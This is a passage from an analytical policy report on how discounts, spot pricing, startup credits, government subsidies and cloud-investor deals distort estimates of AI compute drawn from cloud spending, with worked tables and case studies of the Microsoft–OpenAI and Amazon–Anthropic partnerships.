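### Privately negotiated discounts

Large customers also negotiate their own rates, typically a percentage discount in return for committing to spend a set amount over several years. The providers don't publish these rates, and Google states on its public price pages that the listed prices exclude them. SemiAnalysis observes that most GPU rental volume is under private contracts of six months or longer, which suggests that published prices are least informative about the customers a regulator cares most about.

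An outsider who wants to turn such a customer's bill into chip-hours has one equation with two unknowns:

Chip-hours = spend ÷ (list price × (1 − discount))

Public price lists don't show the discounts customers get. At AWS's list price for H100s, $1 million buys 145,000 chip-hours, compared with 208,000 at a 30% discount and 291,000 at a 50% discount. Applying an average discount to every customer might give roughly the right total, but it would overstate the computing of customers with small discounts and understate that of customers with large ones. The largest buyers probably get the largest discounts, so the average would understate the computing of the customers the strict tier is meant to cover.

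Knowing a customer's overall discount might not be enough to estimate compute use from spending, because the discount may not apply to the whole bill. Google Cloud's *Discount Exclusions*, last changed in October 2024, lists products that fall outside its discounts, including offerings that already carry a committed-use discount, spot capacity, support, and "certain TPUs and GPUs", without naming the models. A customer with 20% off might therefore save on storage but pay full price for GPUs. If Google applied these terms to everyone, negotiated discounts would distort AI spending less than they distort cloud spending in general. But the largest customers can presumably negotiate the exclusions too, and contracts with AI companies the provider has invested in may follow none of the usual terms.

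Google Cloud describes the flexible-commitment prices in its general price list as "representative only" and sends customers to their own account pages for the price that applies.

The provider and the customer both know the rate. Google customers can export their own price history, which shows the discounted price separately from the list price. A regulator with access to those records could correct for the discount, but one working from total spending and public prices could not.

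### Spot capacity

The spot price is the reduced price of spare capacity that the provider may take back at short notice. The customer makes no commitment and pays only for the time used, so timing and idle distortion are almost zero, but the rate distortion is the largest of any published contract. Google Cloud's *Spot VMs pricing* lists discounts of up to 91% for many machine types and GPUs, and the prices can change once a day.

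Spot prices vary widely. In June 2026, DoiT's *AWS EC2 p5.48xlarge* listed the same H100 machine at $16.53 an hour in one part of AWS's Virginia region and $54.38 in another, or $2.07 and $6.80 per chip-hour. The higher price was only 1% below the list price. DoiT put the Ohio price at about $12 an hour, with an interruption rate of 10–15%. At that price, $1 million buys 665,000 chip-hours. An analyst who knows only that a customer uses spot capacity therefore can't correct the bill for the discount, which could be anything from 1% to 78%.

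Interruptions make spot capacity harder to use for large jobs. A big training run spreads one model across many machines that constantly exchange results, so losing one usually stops the rest. The developers then have to find a replacement and restart from the last saved copy. They also get little warning. Google gives 30 seconds' notice, according to Thunder Compute's *Google Cloud GPU Instances*, a guide from a competing provider.

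If a job runs on 64 machines, or 512 H100s, and each machine has an independent 10% chance of interruption in a month, the chance that all 64 last the month is about 0.1%. The developers should expect six or seven interruptions. If they save their progress every hour and need half an hour to restart, they lose about an hour per interruption on average, and less than 1% of the month in total. Google Cloud's *Consumption options* lists model pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of training, as a suitable use for spot capacity if the work can tolerate disruption.

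The calculation assumes that a replacement is always available, which is doubtful for hundreds of identical machines. Providers take spot machines back when other customers want them, so a developer is likely to lose many at once, when no others are free. Spare capacity is scarce now. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2026 that the company had largely sold out of big blocks of capacity through 2027, though it keeps some for on-demand use, according to CNA's *Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says* (2026). InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that users have struggled to get even ordinary machines on demand.

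Spot prices are therefore more likely to distort the bills of small and medium-sized customers, whose jobs fit on a few machines, than those of developers training the largest models. They could matter for the lower tiers and for customers who run many small experiments at once.

### Twelve months of one commitment

A hypothetical example shows how the distortions combine. A customer buys a one-year plan, similar to a Savings Plan, at $4.20 per H100-hour, 40% below the list price of $7.00. They commit to $840 an hour, enough for 200 chips, and pay half of the year's total in January and the rest in equal monthly instalments. The project starts slowly, needs 300 chips in October and then winds down. The customer pays the list price for the 100 extra chips in October. Every month has 730 hours, and use is steady within each month.

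Amortised cost spreads the upfront payment evenly over the twelve months it covers. The plan doesn't reserve any machines, so the unused part of the commitment adds no chip-hours.

| Month | Chips in use | Chip-hours | Cash paid | Amortised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | 29,200 | $3,985,800 | $613,200 |
| February | 40 | 29,200 | $306,600 | $613,200 |
| March | 100 | 73,000 | $306,600 | $613,200 |
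| April | 100 | 73,000 | $306,600 | $613,200 |
| May | 150 | 109,500 | $306,600 | $613,200 |
| June | 150 | 109,500 | $306,600 | $613,200 |
| July | 200 | 146,000 | $306,600 | $613,200 |
| August | 200 | 146,000 | $306,600 | $613,200 |
| September | 200 | 146,000 | $306,600 | $613,200 |
| October | 300 | 219,000 | $817,600 | $1,124,200 |
| November | 200 | 146,000 | $306,600 | $613,200 |
| December | 50 | 36,500 | $306,600 | $613,200 |
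| Year | – | 1,262,900 | $7,869,400 | $7,869,400 |

Suppose the strict tier begins at $1 million a month. The customer's cash payments cross that threshold only in January, when they are running 40 chips. Their amortised cost crosses it only in October. At the list price, $1 million would buy about 143,000 chip-hours, and the customer uses more than that in every month from July to November.

The January result is distorted by the timing of the payment. Dividing that month's cash by its chip-hours gives $136.50 per chip-hour, while the same calculation for July gives $2.10. Amortising the payment removes this error but not the effect of the discount, which keeps the customer below the threshold in July, August, September and November. The customer crosses it in October only because the extra chips are billed at list price. If the plan had covered all 300 chips, October's amortised cost would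 have been $919,800, and the customer would never have reached the strict tier.

Amortised cost includes idle capacity. If the threshold is lowered to $600,000 a month to allow for the discount, this measure puts the customer in the strict tier all year, including January and February, when they use only a fifth of what they are paying for.

Over the year, the customer leaves 32% of the commitment unused, at a cost of $2.36 million. Its effective price is $6.23 per chip-hour, only 11% below list despite the 40% discount. In general, the effective price of a commitment is the contract rate divided by the share used, so this plan would cost more than paying on demand if the customer used less than 60% of it. A regulator who divided the year's spending by the contract rate of $4.20 would get 1.87 million chip-hours, almost 50% more than the customer used.

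An annual threshold would remove the timing distortion in this example because the plan runs from January to December, so the cash and amortised totals for the year are the same. It would not work for a plan that began in July or lasted longer than a year. A customer who prepaid for 200 chips over three years at $3.00 an hour, close to AWS's three-year rate, would pay $15.8 million at once. With a threshold of $10 million a year in cash spending, they would be in the strict tier only in the first year, even if they ran the same 200 chips for all three. Their amortised cost would be $5.3 million a year, below the threshold throughout.

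## Startup credits, free trials and public subsidies

Commitments and spot capacity lower the price of a chip-hour, but the customer still pays for it. Credits, free trials and public subsidies can let a customer run the same chips for little or nothing.

### How a credit appears on the bill

Cloud providers give startups credits in the hope of keeping them as paying customers. AWS (2026) reports that its Activate programme has given startups more than $8 billion in credits since 2013 and has over 350,000 members, an average of about $23,000 per member. The credits pay for more than 200 services, including storage, databases and access to other companies' AI models, so a startup may spend very little of its balance on renting chips.

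Every month, AWS applies a customer's credits to all eligible new charges, and the customer can't choose which charges they cover. AWS asks for cash only when the credits run out. Credits don't cover earlier bills, and most expire within one or two years.

A bill typically lists the month's usage at its normal price, then subtracts the credit as a negative line item. Suppose a startup has $200,000 in AWS credits and uses AWS only to run one machine with eight H100s around the clock, at the list price of $6.88 per chip-hour and 730 hours per month.

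| Month | Chip-hours | Usage | Credit | Amount due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to April, each month | 5,840 | $40,179 | −$40,179 | $0 |
| May | 5,840 | $40,179 | −$39,283 | $896 |
| June | 5,840 | $40,179 | $0 | $40,179 |
| Six months | 35,040 | $241,075 | −$200,000 | $41,075 |

The startup uses the same amount of computing every month but pays nothing until May. Dividing its six months of cash payments by the list price gives about 6,000 chip-hours, a sixth of the true figure. Dividing the usage column by the list price gives the correct figure for every month, so a provider can correct for credits by ignoring the negative credit line.

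### The AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft programmes

The three largest clouds each run a startup programme with a published limit on credits. The funding stages in the table follow the usual order of venture capital rounds, which is pre-seed, seed, Series A and Series B. InnMind's *Microsoft for Startups*, a guide on a site that collects offers for founders, is the source for Microsoft's eligibility rules as of October 2026.

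| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | $200,000 | $350,000 for AI startups, $200,000 for others | $150,000 |
| Company age | up to 10 years | up to 5 years | – |
| Funding stage | before Series B | seed round in the last five years or Series A in the last year | pre-seed to Series B |
| Earlier credits from the same provider | less than the new award | $5,000 at most | less than $350,000 |
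| Main condition for the ceiling | backing from a partner investor or accelerator | venture funding and a product built on Google's Gemini models | sustained use of ten Azure services |

Startups without a partner investor get $1,000 in credits from AWS, and some can get up to $5,000 over time. AI startups can ask for more than $200,000. The vendor Wring lists up to $1 million for companies in AWS's generative AI accelerator. The published maximums aren't entirely consistent, since AWS still advertised a limit of $100,000 on the programme's application page, *Apply for Activate Credits*, in June 2026.

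Google Cloud's credits for AI startups cover 100% of eligible charges in the first year, up to $250,000, and 20% in the second, up to another $100,000, according to its *Our AI program is built to accelerate AI Startups*. To collect the full $100,000, a startup would have to use $500,000 of services in the second year and pay $400,000 itself. If it had used $250,000 in the first year, its usage would have doubled while its cash spending rose from nothing to $400,000. The credits cover only Google's own products, and only those it bills by use.

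Microsoft releases its credits in steps. InnMind puts the starting balance at $200, down from the $1,000 Microsoft offered in June. The balance rises to $5,000 when a startup proves it is a registered business, and then to $25,000 and $50,000 as it uses more Azure services. The last step, to $150,000, requires about $3,000 of usage a month for roughly 60 days. Most startups with a referral from a partner investor begin at $100,000.

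A startup can hold credits from AWS, Google and Microsoft at once. Google's and Microsoft's limits on earlier credits apply only to their own credits, and Microsoft invites applications from startups that already use another cloud. The maximum awards from the three companies add up to $700,000. Collecting several awards from the same provider is harder. At AWS, a startup that has already received $10,000 and then qualifies for $100,000 gets only the remaining $90,000.

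### Credit ceilings converted into operations

At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations in an hour. The table shows what a startup could buy by spending the full amount of each credit ceiling on H100s at that provider's list price.

| Programme | Ceiling | Price per H100-hour | H100-hours | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $200,000 | $6.88 | 29,100 | 4.1 × 10^22 |
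| Google Cloud | $350,000 | $11.06 | 31,600 | 4.5 × 10^22 |
| Microsoft | $150,000 | $12.29 | 12,200 | 1.7 × 10^22 |
| All three | $700,000 | – | 72,900 | 1.0 × 10^23 |

All three programmes together would cover about a thousandth of 10^26 operations, the threshold in Executive Order 14110. At AWS's list price, 10^26 operations would cost about $480 million, and Wring's figure of $1 million would buy 2.1 × 10^23.

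Credits buy somewhat more compute on cheaper chips. Google's TPU v6e costs $1.35 an hour under flex-start, which Google bills by use. If the credits apply there, $350,000 would buy 3.4 × 10^23 operations, about a third of one percent of 10^26. Ordinary startup credits are therefore too small to keep the training of a leading model from showing up in cloud spending.

Startup credits could matter for the much lower threshold of 10^23 operations that the same executive order set for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Egan and Heim had left this type of specialised model to other safeguards. A startup with all three awards could just reach the threshold at list prices, and one with only Google's could exceed it by using TPUs. No provider would receive any cash until its own credits ran out, and none would see the startup's use of other providers.

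If tiers depend on cash spending, credits raise the usage needed to reach each tier by the amount of the credit. For example, if a tier begins at $100,000 a year, an AWS customer with $200,000 in credits can use $300,000 of services before reaching it, or 43,600 H100-hours instead of 14,500. With a threshold of $10 million, the same credits let the customer use only 2% more. Credits of this size can keep a customer out of tiers that begin at up to a few hundred thousand dollars a year, but they make little difference above about $1 million. Providers can give far larger credits in exchange for shares.

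### Trial accounts and resold credits

A free trial is a small credit that a provider gives to almost any new user. Microsoft's $200 starting balance would pay for two hours on an Azure machine with eight H100s. Some new users may not be able to rent such a machine, since Microsoft lists access to GPU machines among the extra benefits for startups with a partner investor.

A single free trial provides too little computing to matter, so abuse depends on opening many. Security researchers have documented groups that opened free cloud accounts in bulk to mine cryptocurrency. Mining suits this method because it splits into small independent jobs, whereas training a large model needs fast connections between chips, which are hard to arrange across hundreds of separate accounts. Collecting $100,000 in credit from $200 trials would also take 500 accounts, each with its own apparent owner. Bulk trials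 are therefore mainly a way to steal small amounts of computing, though the provider also ends up misidentifying hundreds of customers.

Sellers advertise discounted cloud credits online, along with accounts that already hold them, but the advertisements don't show how many offers are genuine or how much credit is sold. Google forbids startups to share, split or resell credits and removes those that do from its startup program.

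AWS credits normally belong to a particular account, so a seller would probably have to give the buyer access to that account. The provider would have checked the startup, but someone else would be using the chips. The bill wouldn't show what the buyer paid for the credits. A buyer who paid 50 cents for each dollar of AWS credit would get an H100 for $3.44 an hour, and the provider would record a payment of zero. The account's spending wouldn't reveal the sale, though comparing its activity with the business described in the startup's application might.

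### Subsidised computing in India

Governments also pay for computing, on a larger scale than the startup programmes. India's government runs a portal where startups, researchers and students can rent GPUs from private suppliers at set rates. IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* lists eight H100s at 1,224 rupees an hour in March 2026, or 153 rupees each. That is about $1.70 at 90 rupees to the dollar, already below the $2.74 that buyers were paying specialist clouds in October.

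The 153 rupees appears to be the price before subsidy. IndiaAI asks applicants to submit a draft bill based on its rate list with their subsidy request. India's technology minister also put suppliers' bids for high-end chips at about 150 rupees an hour, according to Outlook Business's *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*. With the standard 40% subsidy, a user would pay about 92 rupees, or $1.02, for an H100-hour. At that price, $10 million would buy 9.8 million H100-hours, almost seven times as many as at AWS's list price.

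Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports, citing a person familiar with the programme, that the government covers the full cost for companies building foundation models (large general-purpose models) and that the 40% subsidy is for other AI work. Ranking customers by what they pay would then put the users with the largest training projects at the bottom.

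The Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office, gives a price of 65 rupees per GPU-hour for more than 38,000 GPUs. This is probably an average after subsidy, because the average bid reported by the minister, 115.85 rupees, comes to about 70 after a 40% reduction.

The portal's prices also don't follow chip performance closely. Eight H200s cost less than eight H100s, and eight H100s on plug-in cards, a slower version of the chip, cost 64% more than eight of the faster version. Converting a bill from this portal into operations requires knowing the exact chip model as well as the subsidy rate.

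### Chinese compute vouchers

Chinese cities and provinces issue compute vouchers, which cover part of the cost of renting AI chips. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) puts their typical value at $140,000 to $200,000 and the maximum in Zhejiang province at 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). It describes the vouchers as large enough for small specialised models but not for training the largest ones.

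Some of the Beijing schemes are bigger and reimburse customers afterwards. Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, an industrial district in the city, refunds up to 30% of GPU rental costs, to a maximum of 20 million yuan per company per year, according to its guide for claimants, *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南*. A company would have to spend about 67 million yuan to receive that much. At roughly 15 yuan per chip-hour, the price implied by the Beijing bid for H100s in October, that spending would rent 4.4 million H100-hours, enough for 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

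Unlike a credit, a refund doesn't reduce what the company pays the cloud provider. The company pays the full 67 million yuan, and the district later returns 20 million. This lowers the company's effective price from 15 yuan to 10.5, but the provider's payment records still reflect the computing it supplied. A regulator using the provider's revenue would not need to adjust for the refund, while one using the company's costs after subsidies would underestimate its computing by 30%.

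Beijing also refunds some computing costs, under rules described in the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *算力券政策申报说明*. Certain research institutions can recover up to half their costs, to a maximum of 30 million yuan. Companies with newly registered models can recover 10%, up to 300,000 yuan. Total subsidies from all levels of government may not exceed half of a contract's computing cost, which limits how far a customer can lower its effective price by combining them.

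Beijing also gives smaller companies free innovation vouchers worth up to 50,000 yuan, which they can use to rent computing for model training. Beijing Municipal Government's *First Batch of 2026 Capital Technological Innovation Vouchers Now Open for Application* (2026) limits the vouchers to three months. A 50,000-yuan voucher would pay for about 3,300 H100-hours at the October bid.

To prevent false subsidy claims, officials in Shanghai collect almost exactly the data a regulator would need to measure compute use. Under the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), applicants report the chip model, the number of chips, and the start and end of every job to the second. Reviewers can ask to see the original computer logs for any job, and an auditor compares contracts with bank records. A sample form lists 128 chips rented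 for 90 days, or 11,520 chip-days, with jobs running for 10,190 of them. Officials can therefore separate idle time from use, which a bill for reserved chips usually doesn't show. However, the form doesn't record how close the chips came to their rated speed.

### Free allocations in Europe and the United States

The European Union lets startups and small companies use public supercomputers for free through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which builds and runs the machines. Larger companies can pay to use them, according to LUMI, the operator of one of the machines.

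EuroHPC provides computing for free, so it divides applicants into bands by chip-hours instead of price. The smallest projects can get access within two working days. *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours for at most three months, with approval in four working days. Projects that need more, for up to a year, go through a separate process with two application deadlines a month. EuroHPC uses these bands to decide access to free computing, not how thoroughly to check users' identities, but they show that an operator can sort users by chip-hours before work begins.

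If the GPUs were H100s, 50,000 hours would cost $137,000 at October's price for completed rentals and $344,000 at AWS's list price. They would provide 7 × 10^22 operations, more than any one of the three startup programmes would buy in H100 time at list price. Four European startups won much larger allocations in 2024, a combined 8 million GPU-hours on the LUMI and Leonardo supercomputers. If each GPU performed like an A100, those hours would provide 3.6 × 10^24 operations. An equal split would give each startup close to 1% of 10^26 operations. At AWS's capacity-block price for an A100, all 8 million hours would have cost $11.8 million.

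In the United States, researchers can apply for free computing through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a federal programme partly supplied by companies. NSF, the federal science funding agency, announced that the cloud company Voltage Park would contribute one million H100-hours. These hours are worth about $2.7 million at October's rental price and can provide 1.4 × 10^24 operations. An account that used a tenth of them would have done more computing than all three startup programmes can buy at list price, without spending any cash.

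### Identity checks without a payment trail

Payments help a provider identify a customer because a bank or card company has already checked the account holder. They also show who is funding the work and whether that changes. The Commerce Department's proposed rule would cover free trials and require providers to record how customers pay, but a customer who uses only credits has no payments to record.

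A card on file gives the provider some information about a startup that is using credits. Microsoft has asked startups for a payment method but charged nothing until their credits expired, and InnMind describes the card as part of the identity check. An uncharged card shows that the customer had a valid card when signing up, but not who is funding the company. The provider may not find out that the card has stopped working until it first tries to charge it.

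Applications for larger credits provide other evidence about the startup. Google Cloud requires the startup's website, email address and billing account to share a domain, and asks for public evidence of its investors. AWS requires a code from the investor or accelerator that supports the application. Microsoft confirms that the company is legally registered before raising its credits to $5,000. A provider may therefore know more about a startup with $200,000 in credits than about an ordinary customer who pays $200,000 by card. Microsoft collects the least evidence for the smallest amount of computing, since its $200 starting balance requires only a personal LinkedIn account, a personal Microsoft account and a card.

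Public schemes can collect more evidence than private ones. Users of India's portal sign in with a government digital identity and submit documents for approval, even if they will pay nothing. Beijing requires contracts, tax invoices and proof of bank payments for its refunds, so the record of payments stays complete.

Evidence from an application describes a company on the day it applied. The founders may later sell the company or pass the account to somebody else. When a paying customer does this, a new card or bank account may alert the provider. The provider gets no such warning if the account still has credits, so it would have to repeat the check, for example when use of AI chips rises suddenly.

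## Cloud investments in AI developers and compute paid for with equity

Startup credits rarely exceed a few hundred thousand dollars, but cloud companies have invested billions in a few developers of leading AI models. In return, the cloud company gets shares or a right to part of the profits. The developer then buys computing from its investor at a privately agreed price. Its bill depends on how much computing it uses, the agreed price, and whether the investment came as cash or credits.

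### Four bills for the same computing

Suppose a cloud company buys 10% of an AI developer for $1 billion in cash. In the same agreement, the developer promises to buy $800 million of computing from the cloud company over two years, at $4.00 per H100-hour. Most of the investment therefore returns to the cloud company as payment for computing. After two years, the developer has used 200 million H100-hours, equivalent to about 11,400 H100s running continuously, and has $200 million of the cash left. The cloud company has spent $200 million more than it received, plus the cost of running the chips, and owns 10% of the developer.

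The two companies negotiate the share price and the chip price together, so they can raise or lower both without changing the rest of the deal. In all four versions below, the cloud company gets its 10% stake, and the developer gets 200 million chip-hours and keeps $200 million in cash. The last row shows how many chip-hours an outsider would estimate by dividing the developer's cash payments by a market price of $4.00 per chip-hour.

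| | High prices | Market prices | Low prices | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash paid for the shares | $1.2 billion | $1 billion | $600 million | $200 million |
| Credits granted for the shares | none | none | none | $800 million |
| Agreed price per chip-hour | $5.00 | $4.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| Cash the developer pays for computing | $1 billion | $800 million | $400 million | $0 |
| Chip-hours used | 200 million | 200 million | 200 million | 200 million |
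| Chip-hours estimated from cash paid | 250 million | 200 million | 100 million | 0 |

The bill overstates the amount of computing by a quarter when prices are high and understates it by half when prices are low. In the version with credits, ignoring the negative credit line corrects the bill, as it did for a startup. That doesn't correct the bill when prices are high or low, because the distortion is in the hourly rate.

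At 40% utilisation, 200 million H100-hours provide 2.8 × 10^26 operations, almost three times the training threshold in Executive Order 14110. A developer with credits on this scale could therefore train a leading model without paying the provider any cash.

Real companies have less freedom than the example suggests, because other investors often buy shares in the same round at the same price and would object to paying extra so that a cloud company can report larger sales. But an agreed compute price can also diverge from the market price unintentionally. A developer that fixed its rate at the market price of late 2023 would have been paying 2.4 times SemiAnalysis's composite index by March 2026.

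### The value of the shares, and the revenue the cloud company books

The effective price counts the shares as part of what the developer gives up:

Effective price = (value of shares given + cash paid − cash received) ÷ chip-hours

If the 10% stake is worth $1 billion when the companies sign, the effective price is $4.00 in all four versions. If it is worth $600 million, the effective price is $2.00 in all four. The effective price therefore depends on the value of the stake, however the bill is worded. That value is harder to observe than the bill, because most AI developers aren't listed on a stock exchange.

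Listed US cloud companies report their revenue under Topic 606, a standard from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, and two of its rules apply here. A seller who accepts something other than cash, such as shares, records it at its fair value on the date the contract begins. Later changes in the value of the shares don't change the revenue. A seller who pays money or shares to a customer subtracts the payment from revenue, unless it gets something distinct in exchange. If the seller overpays for what it gets, it subtracts the excess. Accountants generally apply the same test when a seller buys a customer's shares.

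Revenue, cash payments and list value can all differ for the same quantity of computing. Suppose again that the stake is worth $1 billion. With high prices, the cloud company overpaid for the stake by $200 million, so it should book $800 million in revenue on bills of $1 billion. With low prices, it got shares worth $1 billion for $600 million. The extra $400 million in value counts as payment for computing, which brings revenue to $800 million when added to the $400 million in cash. With credits, revenue is also $800 million, although the developer paid no cash. At a list price of $7.00 per chip-hour, the same 200 million chip-hours would be worth $1.4 billion.

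If the accounting rules are applied strictly, revenue equals the effective price times the chip-hours, regardless of how the companies write the bill. But the rules depend on an independent valuation of the shares, and the latest evidence of a private company's value is often the price its investors have just paid. If the auditors accepted $1.2 billion as a fair price for the shares in the version with high prices, the cloud company would book the full $1 billion as revenue.

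Revenue can also include computing that nobody used. If a customer has paid in advance and the seller expects part of the balance to expire, the seller can book that part as revenue under the rules, in proportion to the customer's use. If the developer in the example let a quarter of its credits expire, it would have used 150 million chip-hours, but the cloud company could still book $800 million.

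### The FTC's study of three partnerships

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer protection agency, ordered five companies to provide information about their AI partnerships. FTC staff reported the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which draws on internal documents up to September 2024 and public information up to January 2025. Staff took the amounts in the table from company statements and press reports.

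| Partnership | Investment | Developer's promised cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | at least $4 billion, before any promise tied to the second $4 billion invested |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | at least $3 billion |

Anthropic promised to spend at least as much with Amazon as Amazon's first $4 billion investment, and more with Google than Google had invested in total. FTC staff call this pattern "circular spending" and say the cloud company is in effect investing by providing computing.

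One cloud company said publicly that different teams had negotiated its investment and the developer's promise to spend on its cloud. But documents from several companies suggest that they saw the two as linked, and one company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another considered the risk small because it could resell the hardware or use it internally if the developer ran out of money.

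The bills in these partnerships probably understate how much computing the developers used, because the developers got discounts. Staff found that some of these discounts were "significantly larger" than certain advertised ones. They cite two public figures for comparison, about 56% off a Google machine with H100s for a three-year commitment and 6% off for an AWS customer who commits to $1 million a year. They don't say which advertised discounts the developers' discounts exceeded, and the published version omits the developers' rates. Which discount they used for comparison matters because a dollar buys more than twice as much computing at 56% off as at 6% off. Staff also had no data on what other large customers negotiate, so the developers' discounts may be normal for buyers of their size.

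The developers gave their investors more than money and shares. Depending on the partnership, the cloud company could use the developer's models, learn how the developer trained them, collect a share of its revenue, or get its help in designing chips. One participant estimated that this help had improved the performance per dollar of its cloud partner's chips. In return, the developers got technical support that might have cost an ordinary customer extra. A full calculation of the effective price would have to include the value of all these benefits, which the companies themselves may not have estimated.

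### What OpenAI paid for Azure in 2016

The best public evidence of the rate a partner actually paid is ten years old and comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI was then a nonprofit research group, and Microsoft owned no part of it. According to an internal Microsoft slide deck described by the technology news site GeekWire, OpenAI got $50 million of computing for $10 million from Amazon Web Services, its first cloud provider. Microsoft offered $60 million of Azure for the same price, and OpenAI switched in late 2016.

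Microsoft's draft terms also required OpenAI to "evangelize" Azure, according to an earlier GeekWire article. Musk wrote that this made him feel nauseous, and OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that Microsoft had already agreed to drop the condition. If it had stayed, OpenAI would have provided advertising as part of the exchange for compute, and invoices would not have included it.

The hourly rate comes from emails Microsoft executives exchanged in 2017 and 2018. PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* reports that OpenAI paid $0.24 per GPU-hour when the list price was $1.15, a discount of 79%. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* covers the same emails and repeats the totals of $10 million and $60 million, but doesn't mention an hourly rate, so the evidence for the rate is one press account of the exhibit.

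OpenAI's total spending was $10 million for services with a list value of $60 million, a ratio of 6, but the hourly GPU prices of $1.15 and $0.24 imply a ratio of about 4.8. At $0.24 an hour, $10 million would buy about 42 million GPU-hours, with a list value of $48 million. The other $12 million of list value may have been storage and other services, or GPUs at different prices. If all $60 million was for GPUs at $1.15 an hour, OpenAI got 52 million GPU-hours. In either case, dividing the $10 million by the list price would give an estimate of 8.7 million GPU-hours, about a fifth or a sixth of the true figure.

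OpenAI was an early user of Azure's N-Series machines, according to NDTV. The GPU in question is long obsolete, so only the ratio is useful for judging deals today.

The emails also suggest that a provider may charge less than half of what computing costs it to supply. Microsoft expected to lose $15 million on the deal over three years. If OpenAI's $10 million was Microsoft's only income from the deal, the computing cost about $25 million to supply, or 42% of its list value. OpenAI was also on course to use its whole three-year allowance in half that time. If it paid in equal instalments over the three years, its monthly payments would have understated its computing use even further.

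In August 2017 Altman asked Microsoft for much more computing, worth about $300 million at list prices. Jason Zander, who ran Azure, was willing to treat a modest loss as a marketing expense, but he refused after his team calculated that this deal would cost Microsoft about $150 million more than the existing one. OpenAI took the project to Google, where it ran a program that played the video game *Dota 2*. Microsoft's executives complained that they were renting out discounted hardware and learning nothing from OpenAI's work. When Microsoft backed OpenAI again in 2019, it got a financial interest and a licence to the technology.

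### Microsoft and OpenAI since 2019

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI had capped its investors' profits, but Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote at the time that the cap was too high to be much of a limit, and that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure sales than from any capped return. Microsoft also built a supercomputer for OpenAI's sole use. According to GeekWire, the companies agreed on a further investment of up to $2 billion in March 2021 and kept it private until January 2023, when Microsoft announced another $10 billion. For almost two years, outsiders adjusting OpenAI's spending for its investor's support wouldn't have known about the second investment.

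The share of the money that came as credits isn't public. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* cites a TechCrunch report that Microsoft credits covered much of the cost of training new models, while OpenAI paid mostly in cash for inference (running finished models to answer users). If that is right, counting only cash would leave out much of the training, which Egan and Heim's threshold and Executive Order 14110 were designed to cover.

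The terms changed in October 2025, when OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services and Microsoft's stake settled at about 27%. According to Financial Express' *Microsoft stock in focus as OpenAI deal gets reworked*, a new agreement in April 2026 keeps Microsoft as the main cloud provider but lets OpenAI serve its products from any cloud. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, but Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

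The $250 billion promise is 18 times what the FTC counted as Microsoft's investment, so OpenAI will have to pay most of it with revenue from sales or money from other investors. This makes the deal less circular than those of 2023. Credits from the original investment can distort only a small part of the bill, though a discount could still apply to all of it.

Microsoft received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI between July and September 2026, after $24.1 billion in the whole fiscal year to June, according to a filing of 28 October summarised in Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). At the latest quarter's rate, OpenAI would need more than six years to spend $250 billion.

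The $10 billion is hard to convert into an amount of computing. It includes OpenAI's revenue-share payments, which Microsoft doesn't separate from cloud sales. Press reports put these payments at 20% of OpenAI's revenue, though neither company has confirmed the percentage. The price OpenAI pays for computing is also secret. If the whole $10 billion went to renting H100s at Azure's list price of $12.29 per chip-hour, it would rent about 370,000 of them for the quarter. At $2.35 per chip-hour, the middle of SemiAnalysis's range for one-year contracts in March, it would rent 1.9 million. OpenAI also uses newer chips, which widens the range of estimates further.

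OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June and $7.2 billion at the end of September, so it paid about $8.8 billion in cash during the quarter, unless other adjustments affected the balance. A tier based on cash received would have counted 12% less than one based on the $10 billion in revenue. Microsoft records gains and losses on its OpenAI shares elsewhere in its accounts, so they don't affect the revenue figure.

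Promised spending is a worse guide to current use than any of these. In January 2026, OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of commercial contracts, according to The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI*. That is about $281 billion, or 28 times what Microsoft booked from OpenAI in the September quarter. A provider can still use its backlog to see early that a customer will be large.

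### The leaked Azure figures

In November 2025 the technology writer Zitron, in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, published figures from what he described as internal documents. According to these figures, OpenAI spent $3.76 billion on inference on Azure in 2024 and $8.67 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment to the *Financial Times*, and nobody has confirmed the numbers.

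The leaked amounts also conflict with earlier press reports, which put inference at $2 billion in 2024 and OpenAI's cost of revenue (a broader category that Zitron takes to be mostly inference) at $2.5 billion in the first half of 2025. Zitron's figure for that half is $5.02 billion, and the leaked amounts are about twice the earlier ones in both periods. A ratio that steady might mean that the two sets of documents record the same usage at different prices, for example before and after a discount, or that OpenAI counts the computing for its free users under another heading. Without the documents, it is impossible to tell which explanation is right.

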